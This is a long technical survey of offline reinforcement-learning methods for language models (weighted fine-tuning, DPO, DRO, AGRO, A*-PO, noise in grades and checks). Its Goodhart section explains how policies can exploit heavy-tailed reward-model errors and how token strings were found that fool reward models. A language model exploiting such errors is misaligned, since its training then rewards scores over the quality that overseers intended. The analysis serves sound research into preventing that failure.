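A training step multiplies the gradient of log π(a|s) by a number, called here the pull on answer a. A positive pull raises the answer's probability, and a negative one lowers it. The table gives the pulls on a₄ and a₁ at β = 2. Training starts at π = π_ref, where the best-fitting V for the squared-error loss is the mean grade, 6. V then rises to 7.67 as the policy approaches π*.

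| Method | a₄ at the start | a₁ at the start | a₄ at π* | a₁ at π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted fine-tuning | 7.39 | 0.22 | 7.39 | 0.22 |
| DPO, with a₄ preferred to a₁ | 1 | −1 | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Squared error | 8 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted fine-tuning never lowers a₁'s probability directly. That probability falls only because the probabilities must add up to one and the other answers have larger weights. If the model stores a separate score for each answer, the first update to a₁'s score is proportional to its weight minus its probability times the total weight, 0.22 − 0.25 × 9.22 = −2.08. The scores stop changing when these two terms are equal for every answer.

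If a₁ is the only recorded answer to its prompt, weighted fine-tuning trains the model to produce it, which is the failure Kozakowski and colleagues found. DPO can't use the example. The squared-error loss can lower the answer's probability if V is a good estimate of V* for that prompt, so this loss suits user logs better.

A simple remedy is to add a separate penalty. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) fine-tunes small models with softmax weights over the advantages in each group of answers. For incorrect answers, it adds the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the average probability the model gives the answer's tokens. The slope of this loss increases with p and is ten times as steep at p = 0.9 as near zero, so the method caps p and clips the gradient to keep training stable.

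The method also divides each answer's log-probability by its length. This changes the target, because an answer of 100 tokens gets ten times the weight of an equally good one of 1,000 tokens. If long answers tend to be better, the temperature has to be low enough for their higher grades to outweigh this difference.

Pushing answers down is also risky because it can shift probability to answers that nobody has graded. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between h(a) and h(b), so it improves if log π falls by 1 for the good answer and by 3 for the bad one, even though both answers become less likely.

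DPO can also lower the probability of a correct answer relative to another correct answer. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) uses one pool of correct answers in two ways. Its DPO version pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers to each prompt, requires a minimum gap between their scores, and leaves out the answers in between. Its weighted fine-tuning version keeps every correct answer and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

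### Several graded answers to one prompt

The formula for π* also gives a loss for a group of graded answers. For the recorded answers to a prompt, π*/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). Training can therefore use a softmax to turn the grades into target shares, turn the values of h into current shares in the same way, and minimise the cross-entropy between the two. The pull on each answer is its target share minus its current share. In the running example at β = 2, the initial pulls are −0.23, −0.18, −0.14 and +0.55. With two answers and a target share of 1 for one of them, this is a DPO-style loss.

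*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) presents two contrastive methods for training on graded answers, InfoNCA and NCA, which can also use preferences. It reports that training on grades did better than a preference baseline because it made fuller use of the weaker answers. Like DPO, a group loss that compares only relative shares can make all the recorded answers less likely at once, because its pulls on them add up to zero. NCA is designed to prevent this, and its pairwise form did better than DPO on complex reasoning tasks.

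### Advantage-Leftover Lunch

Using the grade itself as the weight, without an exponential, has a separate justification. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) starts from the new policy's expected reward. This equals the average of r · u over answers from the old policy, where r is an answer's reward and u is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Since u ≥ 1 + log u, the average of r · (1 + log u) is a lower bound on the expected reward if rewards are never negative. Maximising this bound is the same as fine-tuning on the old policy's answers, with each answer weighted by r.

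The bound is exact only when the two policies agree. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, u is 10 but 1 + log u is only about 3.3. But using the bound means the method doesn't need to calculate u, which can be huge for long texts and can destabilise training.

Advantage-Leftover Lunch, or A-LoL, keeps the ratio but limits it. Baheti and colleagues start from the gradient of the expected reward and arrive at the pull

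A · clip(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s), 1 − ε, 1 + ε), with A = r − V_ref(s)

V_ref(s) is the average grade of the reference policy's own answers. To estimate it, A-LoL freezes the reference model and trains a small network on top of its final layer. The reference model first answers a set of validation prompts, and a reward model or classifier grades those answers. With this estimate, A-LoL needs only one graded answer per training prompt, but it also needs a way to grade new answers. A log of human ratings isn't enough unless someone trains a model to predict the ratings.

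A-LoL then drops every training answer with a negative advantage. In the running example, with a baseline of 6, only a₄ has any influence. It samples the remaining answers in proportion to their advantages and also multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, so an answer with an advantage of 4 has 16 times the influence of one with an advantage of 1. This weighting is closer to a filter with graded weights than to the exponential rule, and A-LoL doesn't converge to π*.

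The ratio gives more influence to answers that the model has already made more likely. Without clipping, it made the loss fluctuate wildly. Tighter clipping reduces the ratio's effect, and one variant sets the ratio to 1. Another variant computes and clips the ratio separately for each token, and a third replaces the ratio with a penalty for moving away from π_ref.

Baheti and colleagues compared these versions with DPO and other offline methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, using a benchmark for helpful and harmless assistants. A-LoL's average reward was similar to DPO's, but its results varied less between training runs and its answers were more diverse. Human judges rated its models the most helpful and safe. On a task of writing Reddit replies, A-LoL improved several qualities at once by adding up the scores of several classifiers. The 2023 comparison doesn't cover long reasoning problems,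 which later became the main test of such methods.

### Direct Reward Optimisation

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, is the plainest of the squared-error methods. It trains a policy and a value network together to minimise

½ (r − V(s) − β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)])²

on one graded answer per prompt. The authors prove that (π*, V*) is the only minimum if the record covers exactly the answers that π_ref can produce. The proportions in which the record contains them don't matter. This guarantee requires infinite data.

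With fixed answers, an imperfect baseline can lead to the wrong policy, whereas in most reinforcement learning on fresh samples it adds noise but leaves the average gradient correct. If V stays at the mean grade of 6 in the running example, the best squared-error fit gives a₄ a share of 0.64 instead of the correct 0.80. Subtracting the group's mean grade, as GRPO does, would therefore train the model toward the wrong policy here. KTO, an earlier method for answers marked good or bad, makes a similar simplification by using one normaliser for all the prompts in a batch.

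DRO beat KTO on UltraFeedback, a set of graded chat answers, with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. This evidence is old and fairly narrow. Later experiments with QRPO, which replaces the unknown V* with a value calculated from quantiles, are a better sign that squared-error training works on current models.

### Training on old and fresh answers with one loss

If a prompt has two or more graded answers, the squared-error approach doesn't need a value network. At π*, the quantity r − β h(a) equals V*(s) for every answer to the prompt. Tang, Cohen and colleagues call this generation consistency in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). Their method, AGRO, minimises the variance of r − β h(a) across the answers.

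In the running example, the four values are 3, 5, 6 and 10 when π = π_ref, and their variance is 6.5. At π*, all four values are 7.67 and the variance is zero. AGRO's baseline for each answer is the average of r − β h over the *other* answers. With two answers, the method resembles IPO with the difference in grades in place of a preference. With one answer, the variance can't be calculated, so V has to be learned, as in DRO.

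AGRO was designed for both old and fresh answers. Tang, Cohen and colleagues show why an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty isn't suitable for old ones. The policy gradient's reward term averages over the recorded answers, but the penalty averages over the current policy's answers, so the two don't balance at π*. In the running example, with a separate score for each answer, the reward term at π* pushes a₁ down with force 0.75 while the penalty pushes it up with force 0.15, so the probability of a₁ keeps falling below its correct value.

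AGRO replaces the KL penalty with a squared penalty on h, averaged over the same answers as the reward. In a small test with answers from π_ref, it converged to π*, but the ordinary policy gradient did not. On fresh answers, the two gradients are the same up to a constant factor. Minimising the variance exactly would add another term, because changing the policy also changes which answers it samples. Tang, Cohen and colleagues report improvements over baseline methods on mathematical problems with both kinds of data.

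### Estimating V* before training

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, avoid learning V* during training by estimating it beforehand. Their method is called A\*-PO. For each prompt, the reference policy writes eight answers, a checker grades them 0 or 1, and the estimate is

V̂(s) = β log [average of exp(r/β) over the eight answers]

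Training then samples one answer per prompt from the current policy and takes a few steps on the squared-error loss. A\*-PO is therefore an online method, although its first stage uses a fixed policy and can run on many machines at once.

The first stage uses β = 0.5 and the second uses β = 0.001. If one of the eight answers is correct, V̂ is 0.29 at β = 0.5, so the correct answer is 0.71 above it. If the first stage also used β = 0.001, V̂ would be 0.998 and correct answers would get almost no reinforcement. But because the two stages use different values of β, the regression can't fit its targets. Zero error would require multiplying the correct answer's probability by e⁷⁰⁰.

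This does little harm on fresh samples, because any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average gradient unchanged. In effect, A\*-PO is a policy gradient with a baseline calculated in advance and a weak penalty for leaving π_ref. The same settings would be a mistake on a fixed record, where the baseline changes the solution.

The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition mathematics. REBEL regresses on the difference between two answers' rewards. The last column is the KL divergence from π_ref.

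| Method | Training hours | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 62.8 | 30.6 | 0 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 74.4 | 34.0 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 73.2 | 34.0 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 74.6 | 34.7 | 0.124 |
| A\*-PO | 11.0 | 76.2 | 34.3 | 0.078 |

MATH500 has 500 problems, so sampling error is about 2 points on each score, and the methods are roughly equal in accuracy. The time savings are clearer, even with the first stage counted. However, GRPO had only two answers per prompt in this comparison. With pass/fail grades, it learns nothing from a prompt when both answers pass or both fail, so larger groups might have changed its results.

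### Teaching models to ask questions

Two papers from 2026 use plain advantage weighting to train models to ask for information. Offline training suits conversations because every new sample needs a real or simulated person to reply.

In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) collected 2,281 interviews between people from oral histories, academic research, journalism and US Supreme Court hearings. They trained models to produce the interviewer's next question. The reward for a question is the number of names, events and other entities that first appear in the reply. Returns discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the model itself learns to predict the baseline.

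The raw returns average 7.4 but reach 453, mainly because some questions in the oral histories led to very long stories. At the temperature of 1 that De Lima and Yang used, a return 10 above its predicted value would have a weight of about 22,000 without rescaling or a cap, so the results depend heavily on how the training code limits the weights.

For each of 100 excerpts, three crowd workers rated questions from four sources on five-point scales. The models in the table are versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

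| Source of the question | Moves forward | Steers | Relevant | Probes | Fits the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 3.89 | 3.75 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.97 |
| Model with instructions only | 4.25 | 4.07 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.20 |
| Equal weights | 3.65 | 3.64 | 4.01 | 3.57 | 3.96 |
| Advantage weights | 3.70 | 3.67 | 3.89 | 3.45 | 3.99 |

The weighted model scored slightly higher than the equally weighted one on three scales and slightly lower on two. It also predicted the real interviewers' words a little less well on all four types of interview. This is a fair comparison of weighting with ordinary fine-tuning, and it shows no clear benefit. The comparison doesn't show whether the weighted model would draw out more new information, because no respondent answered its questions. Counting new names is also a crude measure of how good a question is.

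Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, had more success with requests that leave out something important, such as "recommend a laptop" without a budget. They took 4,930 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed details to make them vague. A second language model, which could see the missing details, proposed several questions at each point in a conversation. A simulated user replied, revealing a detail only if the question asked for it.

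Each question's grade combines the number of details it obtained with the average outcome of the conversations that continued from that point. Zhang, Bao and colleagues convert the grades at each point in a conversation to z-scores and fine-tune with weights of exp(A/β). All the questions and replies exist before training starts, so training doesn't require the simulated user.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B on 250 requests in three versions. The two vague versions hide what the user wants done, and the "very vague" one also removes most details.

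| Training | Asks, vague (%) | Asks, very vague (%) | Asks, complete (%) | Details per exchange, very vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| None, instructed to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 | 0.38 |
| Imitating the best conversations | 82.0 | 85.6 | 6.4 | 0.80 |
| Advantage weights | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitation. Advantage weights add about 6 points, roughly twice the sampling error of that gain. The gain also combines the effect of the weights with that of different training data, because the weighted model trained on all the proposed questions and the imitating model only on the best conversations. Training a model on all the questions with equal weights would separate the two effects, but the paper's ablations change only the grades. Removing the later outcomes from the grades lowered the score for how well final answers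 covered the user's needs from 0.67 to 0.60 on very vague requests. Removing the immediate count of details lowered the number of details that questions obtained per exchange from 0.76 to 0.68 on vague requests.

Under exponential weights, questions that obtained nothing are weak positive examples, not negative ones as Zhang, Bao and colleagues describe them, since a z-score of −1.5 at β = 1 still gives a weight of 0.22. The weights also don't suppress asking when every question is equally useless, which is their explanation for why the model asks few questions about complete requests. Equal grades give z-scores of zero and weights of 1, so the model imitates all of those questions. The model that imitated the best conversations asked almost as few, which suggests the training examples are the more likely cause.

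The method worked on other models too. It raised the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model asked questions in response to vague requests from 0.8% to 76.6%. All of these tests used a cooperative simulated user, but real users may answer partially, change the subject or lose patience.

### Fixed answers or fresh samples

Reinforcement learning with fresh samples aims at the same π* but measures the distance to it in the opposite direction. Substituting the formula for π* into the training objective gives

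E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = V*(s) − β KL(π‖π*)

Maximising the objective therefore minimises KL(π‖π*). Weighted fine-tuning minimises KL(π*‖π), provided that the answers are sampled from π_ref. If the model can represent π* exactly, both divergences are minimised at π*. If it can't, weighted fine-tuning may give high probability to bad answers that lie between good ones, as with the robot's two grips. Training on fresh samples penalises those bad answers whenever the model produces them.

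*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes a related argument about imitating an expert. The usual reason for using fresh samples is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. The paper adds a second reason, that the model may be unable to represent the expert. The obvious case is a small model learning from a much larger one.

The usual explanation still matters for long answers. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a student model may start its answers in ways that are rare in its teacher's data, and then continue unreliably. Fresh samples from the student include these beginnings, but each one takes computation to generate and needs a grade. Tang, Cohen and colleagues summarise the earlier evidence as a trade-off in which offline methods use far fewer resources but generally improve a model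 less.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method that reuses samples from earlier in the same training run matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and needed fewer samples. This differs from training on a fixed dataset because new samples keep arriving. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also separates where the answers come from (the current model or elsewhere) from whether the dataset is fixed. The result shows that somewhat out-of-date answers can still be useful, but not that a fixed set of old answers is enough.

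Offline training is often followed by training on fresh samples, and the best offline model is not always the best starting point for that second stage. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a range of losses and then gave them identical reinforcement learning. The models' ranking afterward differed considerably from their ranking before. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability gave the best scores before reinforcement learning and the worst scores after it.

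They attribute this to training on answers that the model would rarely produce itself. Their method, PEAR, weights each token by how likely the model being trained is to write the rest of the recorded answer, relative to the model that originally wrote it. After reinforcement learning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 38.3% of the puzzles, compared with 13.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. This was among the largest gains in tests on six models.

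Unlike advantage weights, PEAR's weights measure whether an answer suits the model, not how good it is. In principle, the two can be combined by multiplying exp(r/β) by π_ref/μ, which would make π* the target of weighted fine-tuning even when another model wrote the answers. But such ratios are extreme for long texts. If π_ref gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 1% lower than μ does, the ratio for the whole answer is 0.00004. PEAR therefore clips its ratios and can calculate them over blocks of tokens.

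The choice between a fixed record and fresh samples depends first on whether new answers are easy to grade reliably. For mathematics and programming, automatic checks usually make fresh samples the better choice, though faulty checks can harm training. When grades come from users, experts or real conversations, weighted fine-tuning is a sensible default because it needs few changes to ordinary fine-tuning and keeps the model close to the recorded answers. A squared-error method is worth the extra work if the record contains many bad answers that the model would otherwise produce. Another option is to train a reward model to grade fresh samples, but the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

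Fresh samples also help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Brantley and colleagues' guarantee for A\*-PO assumes that the starting model has some minimum chance of solving each problem, and their procedure can drop prompts on which all eight initial answers fail. For those prompts, a stronger model or a person can supply solutions that the model wouldn't find by sampling. Weighted fine-tuning on these answers can come first, followed by reinforcement learning once the model begins to solve the problems itself. The temperature and other settings for fine-tuning should then be chosen by how well the model performs after reinforcement learning.

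## What random error in the scores does to the weights

Suppose a grader marks some answers too high and others too low but is right on average. In a large record, these errors cancel if the weights are proportional to the score, as in the version of reward-weighted regression that Štrupl and colleagues analyse. An action's average weight then equals its expected return. With exponential weights the errors don't cancel, because an error upwards adds more to the weight than an equal error downwards takes away.

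For example, suppose an answer has a true advantage of 0, and the grader is equally likely to mark it one point too high or one point too low. At β = 0.5, its weight is e² (7.39) half of the time and e⁻² (0.14) the other half. The average weight is 3.76, but an accurate grade would give a weight of 1.

### The noise bonus

Let the observed advantage be A + ε, where A is the true advantage and ε is an error that averages zero. If the record contains many examples of an action in a state, the fitted policy depends on their average weight:

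E[exp((A + ε)/β)] = exp(A/β) · E[exp(ε/β)]

By Jensen's inequality, the second factor is at least 1. If ε is normal with variance σ², the factor is exp(σ²/(2β²)), which gives

mean weight = exp(A/β + σ²/(2β²)) = exp([A + σ²/(2β)]/β)

The policy is therefore the same as if the grades were accurate and the action's advantage were σ²/(2β) higher.

At β = 0.5, an answer with an advantage of 0.5 and no grading error gets a weight of 2.7. An answer with a true advantage of 0 and a grading error with σ = 1 gets an average weight of 7.4, because the error has the same effect on the mean weight as adding a bonus of 1 to the advantage. The worse answer therefore has almost three times as much influence per example, on average. If four people grade it independently and the weight uses their average grade, the error variance falls to a quarter and the mean weight falls to 1.6. The averaging has to come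 before the exponential, because averaging four weights instead of four grades leaves the mean at 7.4.

Lowering β makes the problem worse. It sharpens the true difference between two actions, but the bonus also grows in proportion to 1/β. If one action is better by Δ and the worse one's score has error variance σ², the worse action gets more weight whenever β is below σ²/(2Δ), which is 1 in the example.

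A few badly overrated examples produce most of the bonus. Half of the erratic answer's total weight comes from the 2.3% of its examples that the grader marked at least 2 points too high. Each example of the erratic answer has a 69% chance of getting less weight than the accurately graded answer. In a record with only ten examples of the erratic answer, the bonus is usually smaller than the formula predicts, but occasionally much larger.

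### Equal and unequal errors

If the errors for every answer to a prompt have the same variance, the factor exp(σ²/(2β²)) multiplies all the weights and cancels when the policy's probabilities are normalised. The errors still waste data, because they multiply the effective fraction of the record by exp(−σ²/β²), as a spread of true advantages does.

If the noise variance differs only between prompts, prompts with noisier grades gain influence because AWR omits the normalizer Z(s). At β = 0.5, a prompt with σ = 1 counts 4.5 times as much as one with σ = 0.5, unless each weight is divided by the average weight for its prompt.

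The ranking of actions changes only when the variance of the error differs between actions in the same state. Such differences are probably common, because graders are likely to disagree more about an unusual proof than a standard one, and more about a long essay than a short factual reply.

When there are few answers, normalising within a prompt also limits the extra weight an answer gains from random error, because even a very high grade can't push its share of the prompt's weight above 1. Suppose every prompt has one accurately graded answer with an advantage of 0.5 and one erratically graded answer with a true advantage of 0 and σ = 1. At β = 0.5, the erratically graded answers should get 0.27 of the total weight. They get 0.73 with the raw weights, but an average of 0.35 if the two weights for each prompt add up to one.

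### Luck in the returns

Returns also vary by chance when outcomes depend partly on luck, even without grading errors. Peng and colleagues exponentiate the return that followed each recorded action, so a lucky outcome raises that action's weight just as a grading error in its favor would.

Wang, Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options with no later consequences. Arm one pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and arm two always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded choices are arm one. The baseline is the same for both arms and cancels, so the two ways of weighting are

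```
weights from returns   arm one: (1 + exp(1/β))/2    arm two: exp(0.9/β)
weights from Q         arm one: exp(0.5/β)          arm two: exp(0.9/β)
```

Multiplying by the arms' shares of the record and normalising gives the policies in the table.

| Weights | Arm one's share, β = 1 | Arm one's share, β = 0.1 | Average payoff, β = 1 | Average payoff, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
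| From returns | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| From Q | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

At β = 0.1, weighting by returns does worse than plain imitation. Arm one's winning choices have a return of 1, compared with 0.9 for arm two, and at low temperatures this small difference outweighs all the losing choices. Wang, Novikov and colleagues state that weighting by returns favours arm one at every temperature. This is correct by the formula, which gives arm one a minimum share of 0.58, at β = 0.46.

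This also depends on how often each arm appears in the record. If the two arms were equally common, weighting by returns would favour arm two at moderate temperatures and would favour arm one only below about β = 0.14.

Filtering by returns doesn't solve the problem. The average return in the record is 0.63, so a filter set at the average keeps arm one's wins and all of arm two's choices, in equal numbers. A stricter cut-off of 0.95 keeps only arm one's wins. Wang, Novikov and colleagues use the example to argue for a learned Q.

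### Bounded scales

The bonus can't be arbitrarily large if the grades have a fixed minimum and maximum. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability theory, says that for any zero-mean error confined to an interval of width R,

log E[exp(ε/β)] ≤ R²/(8β²)

If scores span a range of width R, random error can multiply an answer's mean weight by at most exp(R²/(8β²)), the same factor as a normal error with a standard deviation of R/2. This is equivalent to adding at most R²/(8β) to the answer's advantage. On a scale from 1 to 10, R is 9, so the factor is at most 12.6 at β = 2 and 1.9 at β = 4.

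The lemma's limit is close to the actual factor at high temperatures but very loose at low ones. In the bandit at β = 1, luck multiplies arm one's mean weight by 1.128, and the limit is 1.133. At β = 0.1, the factor is 74 and the limit is about 268,000. A simpler limit is more useful at β = 0.1, where the factor can't exceed exp((1 − 0.5)/0.1), or about 148, because no payoff exceeds 1.

A bounded scale also makes unequal errors hard to avoid. An error can only lower the score of an answer that deserves the top mark, so grading of that answer is unbiased only if it has no error. With unbiased grading on a scale from 0 to 1, an answer with a true grade of 0.9 can have an error variance of at most 0.09, while one with a true grade of 0.5 can have 0.25. Mediocre answers can therefore get the largest bonus.

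### Heavy-tailed errors

When scores are unbounded, the mean weight may be infinite. Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails than the normal distribution. With σ = 1, the mean of exp(ε/β) is finite only if β is above 0.71. At β = 0.5, where normal errors gave a mean of 7.4, the mean is therefore infinite.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential function of t. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the mean weight is infinite at every temperature. The average weight in a finite record is still finite, but it doesn't converge as the record grows, because the largest error dominates it. Among 10,000 normal errors with σ = 1, the largest is typically 3.8, and at β = 0.5 it multiplies a weight by about 2,000. If the errors follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom,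 scaled to the same σ, the largest is typically above 14 and multiplies a weight by more than a trillion, so one answer determines the policy.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how heavy-tailed scores affect training with a KL penalty, which is the problem AWR's weights solve. They write the score as the sum of true quality and an error. If scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, they prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. If true quality is light-tailed, its average under such a policy approaches the reference policy's average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

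The proof works by raising the probability of a score above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, and the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average, and the divergence is 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 adds the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the scores were normal with the same variance, adding 15 would require a divergence of 150.

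Keeping only the best-scored examples can also fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of true quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, the average true quality of examples scoring above a cut-off falls back to the overall average as the cut-off rises. If the errors are independent and have very light tails, and true quality has no upper limit, the average instead rises without limit.

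Even when errors have light tails, stricter filtering can stop improving quality if the size of the error depends on quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. As filtering gets stricter, average quality approaches 1, not 0 as they report, because among the answers with error, the better ones still pass more often. Quality stops improving in either case. With exponential weights at β = 0.5, the average quality in this example is 0.49, whereas accurate scores would give 2.

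In 2024 they tested two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails in the scores. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but it was unclear whether its scores for random strings of tokens had heavy tails. They also searched for strings with extreme scores, and the best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. That string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results are weak evidence about newer reward models or about scores tied to real-world outcomes such as profits.

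In the comments on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which presents the same results, a reader objected that scores extreme enough to change the policy should be easy to spot as outliers during training. The post had described this kind of failure as impossible to detect from the policy's actions, and now says "difficult". The objection is stronger for a fixed record, because anyone can sort the examples by weight and read the top ones before training begins.

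The post also proposes capping how much training can multiply the odds of any action. A cap on AWR's weights works in much the same way, and it keeps the mean weight finite whatever the errors. Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting the scores is harmful if true quality is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system trained on clipped profits has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

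Another approach is to measure distance differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(π‖π_ref) = log [Σ_a π_ref(a) · (π(a)/π_ref(a))^α] / (α − 1)

This divergence approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and a larger α penalises large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the divergence of order 2 is 11.5 for a threshold of 1,000 and 18.4 for a million, so the more extreme policy now gets the larger penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting this kind of divergence keeps the average score finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores. In their experiments, higher orders also improved the agreement between the scores used in training and a trusted score. They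 added the heavy tails artificially or searched for token sequences that fooled the reward model, so the experiments don't show how common the problem is.

In weighted imitation, weights derived from a limit of order 2 increase linearly with the advantage, with negative values set to zero. Zero-mean errors in the scores then mostly cancel.

### Pass/fail checks

An automatic check of a program or a mathematical answer gives a grade of 1 or 0, and its errors are of two kinds. Let p be the false-positive rate, the chance that the check accepts a wrong answer, and q the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. Write W for exp(1/β), the weight of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one. The mean weights are

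```
correct answer   (1 − q)W + q
wrong answer     pW + (1 − p)
```

If the check were accurate, the ratio of the two mean weights would be W, which grows without limit as β shrinks. When the check makes errors and p + q is below 1, the ratio rises towards (1 − q)/p but never reaches it.

If the check accepts 10% of wrong answers (p = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (q = 0.2), the average weight of a correct answer is at most 8 times that of a wrong one. The ratio is 3.7 at β = 0.5 and 6.9 at β = 0.25, compared with 7.4 and 54.6 for an accurate check. If a third of the recorded answers to a prompt are correct, at most 80% of the trained policy's answers will be correct at any β. If only 5% are correct, the limit is 30%. When β is low enough, the method just becomes a filter that keeps every accepted answer.

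False positives are therefore the more serious problem for weighted imitation. If p is zero, the ratio is (1 − q)W + q, which grows without limit as W increases. False negatives waste correct answers, but a low enough temperature still concentrates training on the correct answers that passed.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the errors two checks made on 500 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A rule-based check wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language-model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The judge's counts imply that (1 − q)/p is at most 1.06, however many of the 500 answers were correct, so exponential weights based on this judge would hardly favour correct answers.

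### An unbiased weight

If p and q are known, there are replacement weights whose averages are correct. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, derived such a correction for rewards, and the same algebra works for weights. Let w₁ be the new weight for accepted answers and w₀ the new weight for rejected ones. Correct answers should average W and wrong ones 1:

```
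(1 − q)w₁ + q w₀   = W
p w₁ + (1 − p)w₀   = 1

w₁ = [(1 − p)W − q] / (1 − p − q)
w₀ = [(1 − q) − pW] / (1 − p − q)
```

With p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and β = 0.5, w₁ is 9.21 and w₀ is 0.09. At β = 0.25, w₁ is 69.9 and w₀ is −6.7. The weight for rejected answers turns negative exactly when W exceeds (1 − q)/p, because positive weights cannot give a ratio above that limit.

A negative weight can break weighted imitation, because training maximises the sum of w · log π(a|s), which grows without limit as π(a|s) approaches zero if w is negative. The average weight over many checks of the same answer is still positive, but if each rejected answer appears only once, a flexible network can increase the sum by pushing the probabilities of negatively weighted answers towards zero. Setting negative weights to zero avoids this but brings back the limit of (1 − q)/p. The alternative is to keep β above 1/log((1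 − q)/p), which is 0.48 in the example.

Correcting the grade before taking the exponential doesn't work, because it only lowers the temperature. The corrected grade is (g − p)/(1 − p − q), where g is the observed 1 or 0, and exponentiating it gives the same relative weights as exponentiating the raw grade with β multiplied by 1 − p − q. Converting the corrected grades to z-scores within a prompt undoes the correction entirely, and Cai and colleagues warn that this can happen unnoticed in GRPO.

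Wang, Liu and Li also cover grades with more than two levels. Their method requires a matrix C, in which each row gives the probabilities of the observed grades for one true grade. For AWR, one would multiply the inverse of C by the list of correct weights. This correction increases variance. In their analysis of pass/fail rewards, the number of samples needed grows with 1/(1 − p − q)², which is about twice as many as without errors at p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, and 11 times as many at p = 0.3 and q = 0.4. They suggest mixing raw and corrected rewards, which reduces variance but adds some bias.

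### Experiments with imperfect checks

Cai and colleagues tested two corrections while training with GRPO on fresh samples. The backward correction uses the corrected grade above and requires both error rates. The forward correction multiplies the gradient of an accepted answer by q and that of a rejected answer by q − 1. The multiplier averages (1 − q)q + q(q − 1) = 0 for correct answers and −(1 − p − q) for wrong ones, so the expected update lowers the probability of wrong answers. The forward correction needs only q, but its negative multipliers make it unsuitable for weighted imitation.

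They first added artificial errors with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. Both corrections improved on uncorrected training and nearly matched training with accurate rewards. Uncorrected training also damaged other abilities. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.7% to 50.0%, while the corrected models scored 60.8% and 61.3%.

In tests with real errors, q was estimated during training by having a small language-model judge recheck 10% of the rejected answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

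| Model | Before training | Rule-based check | Judge only | Check with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
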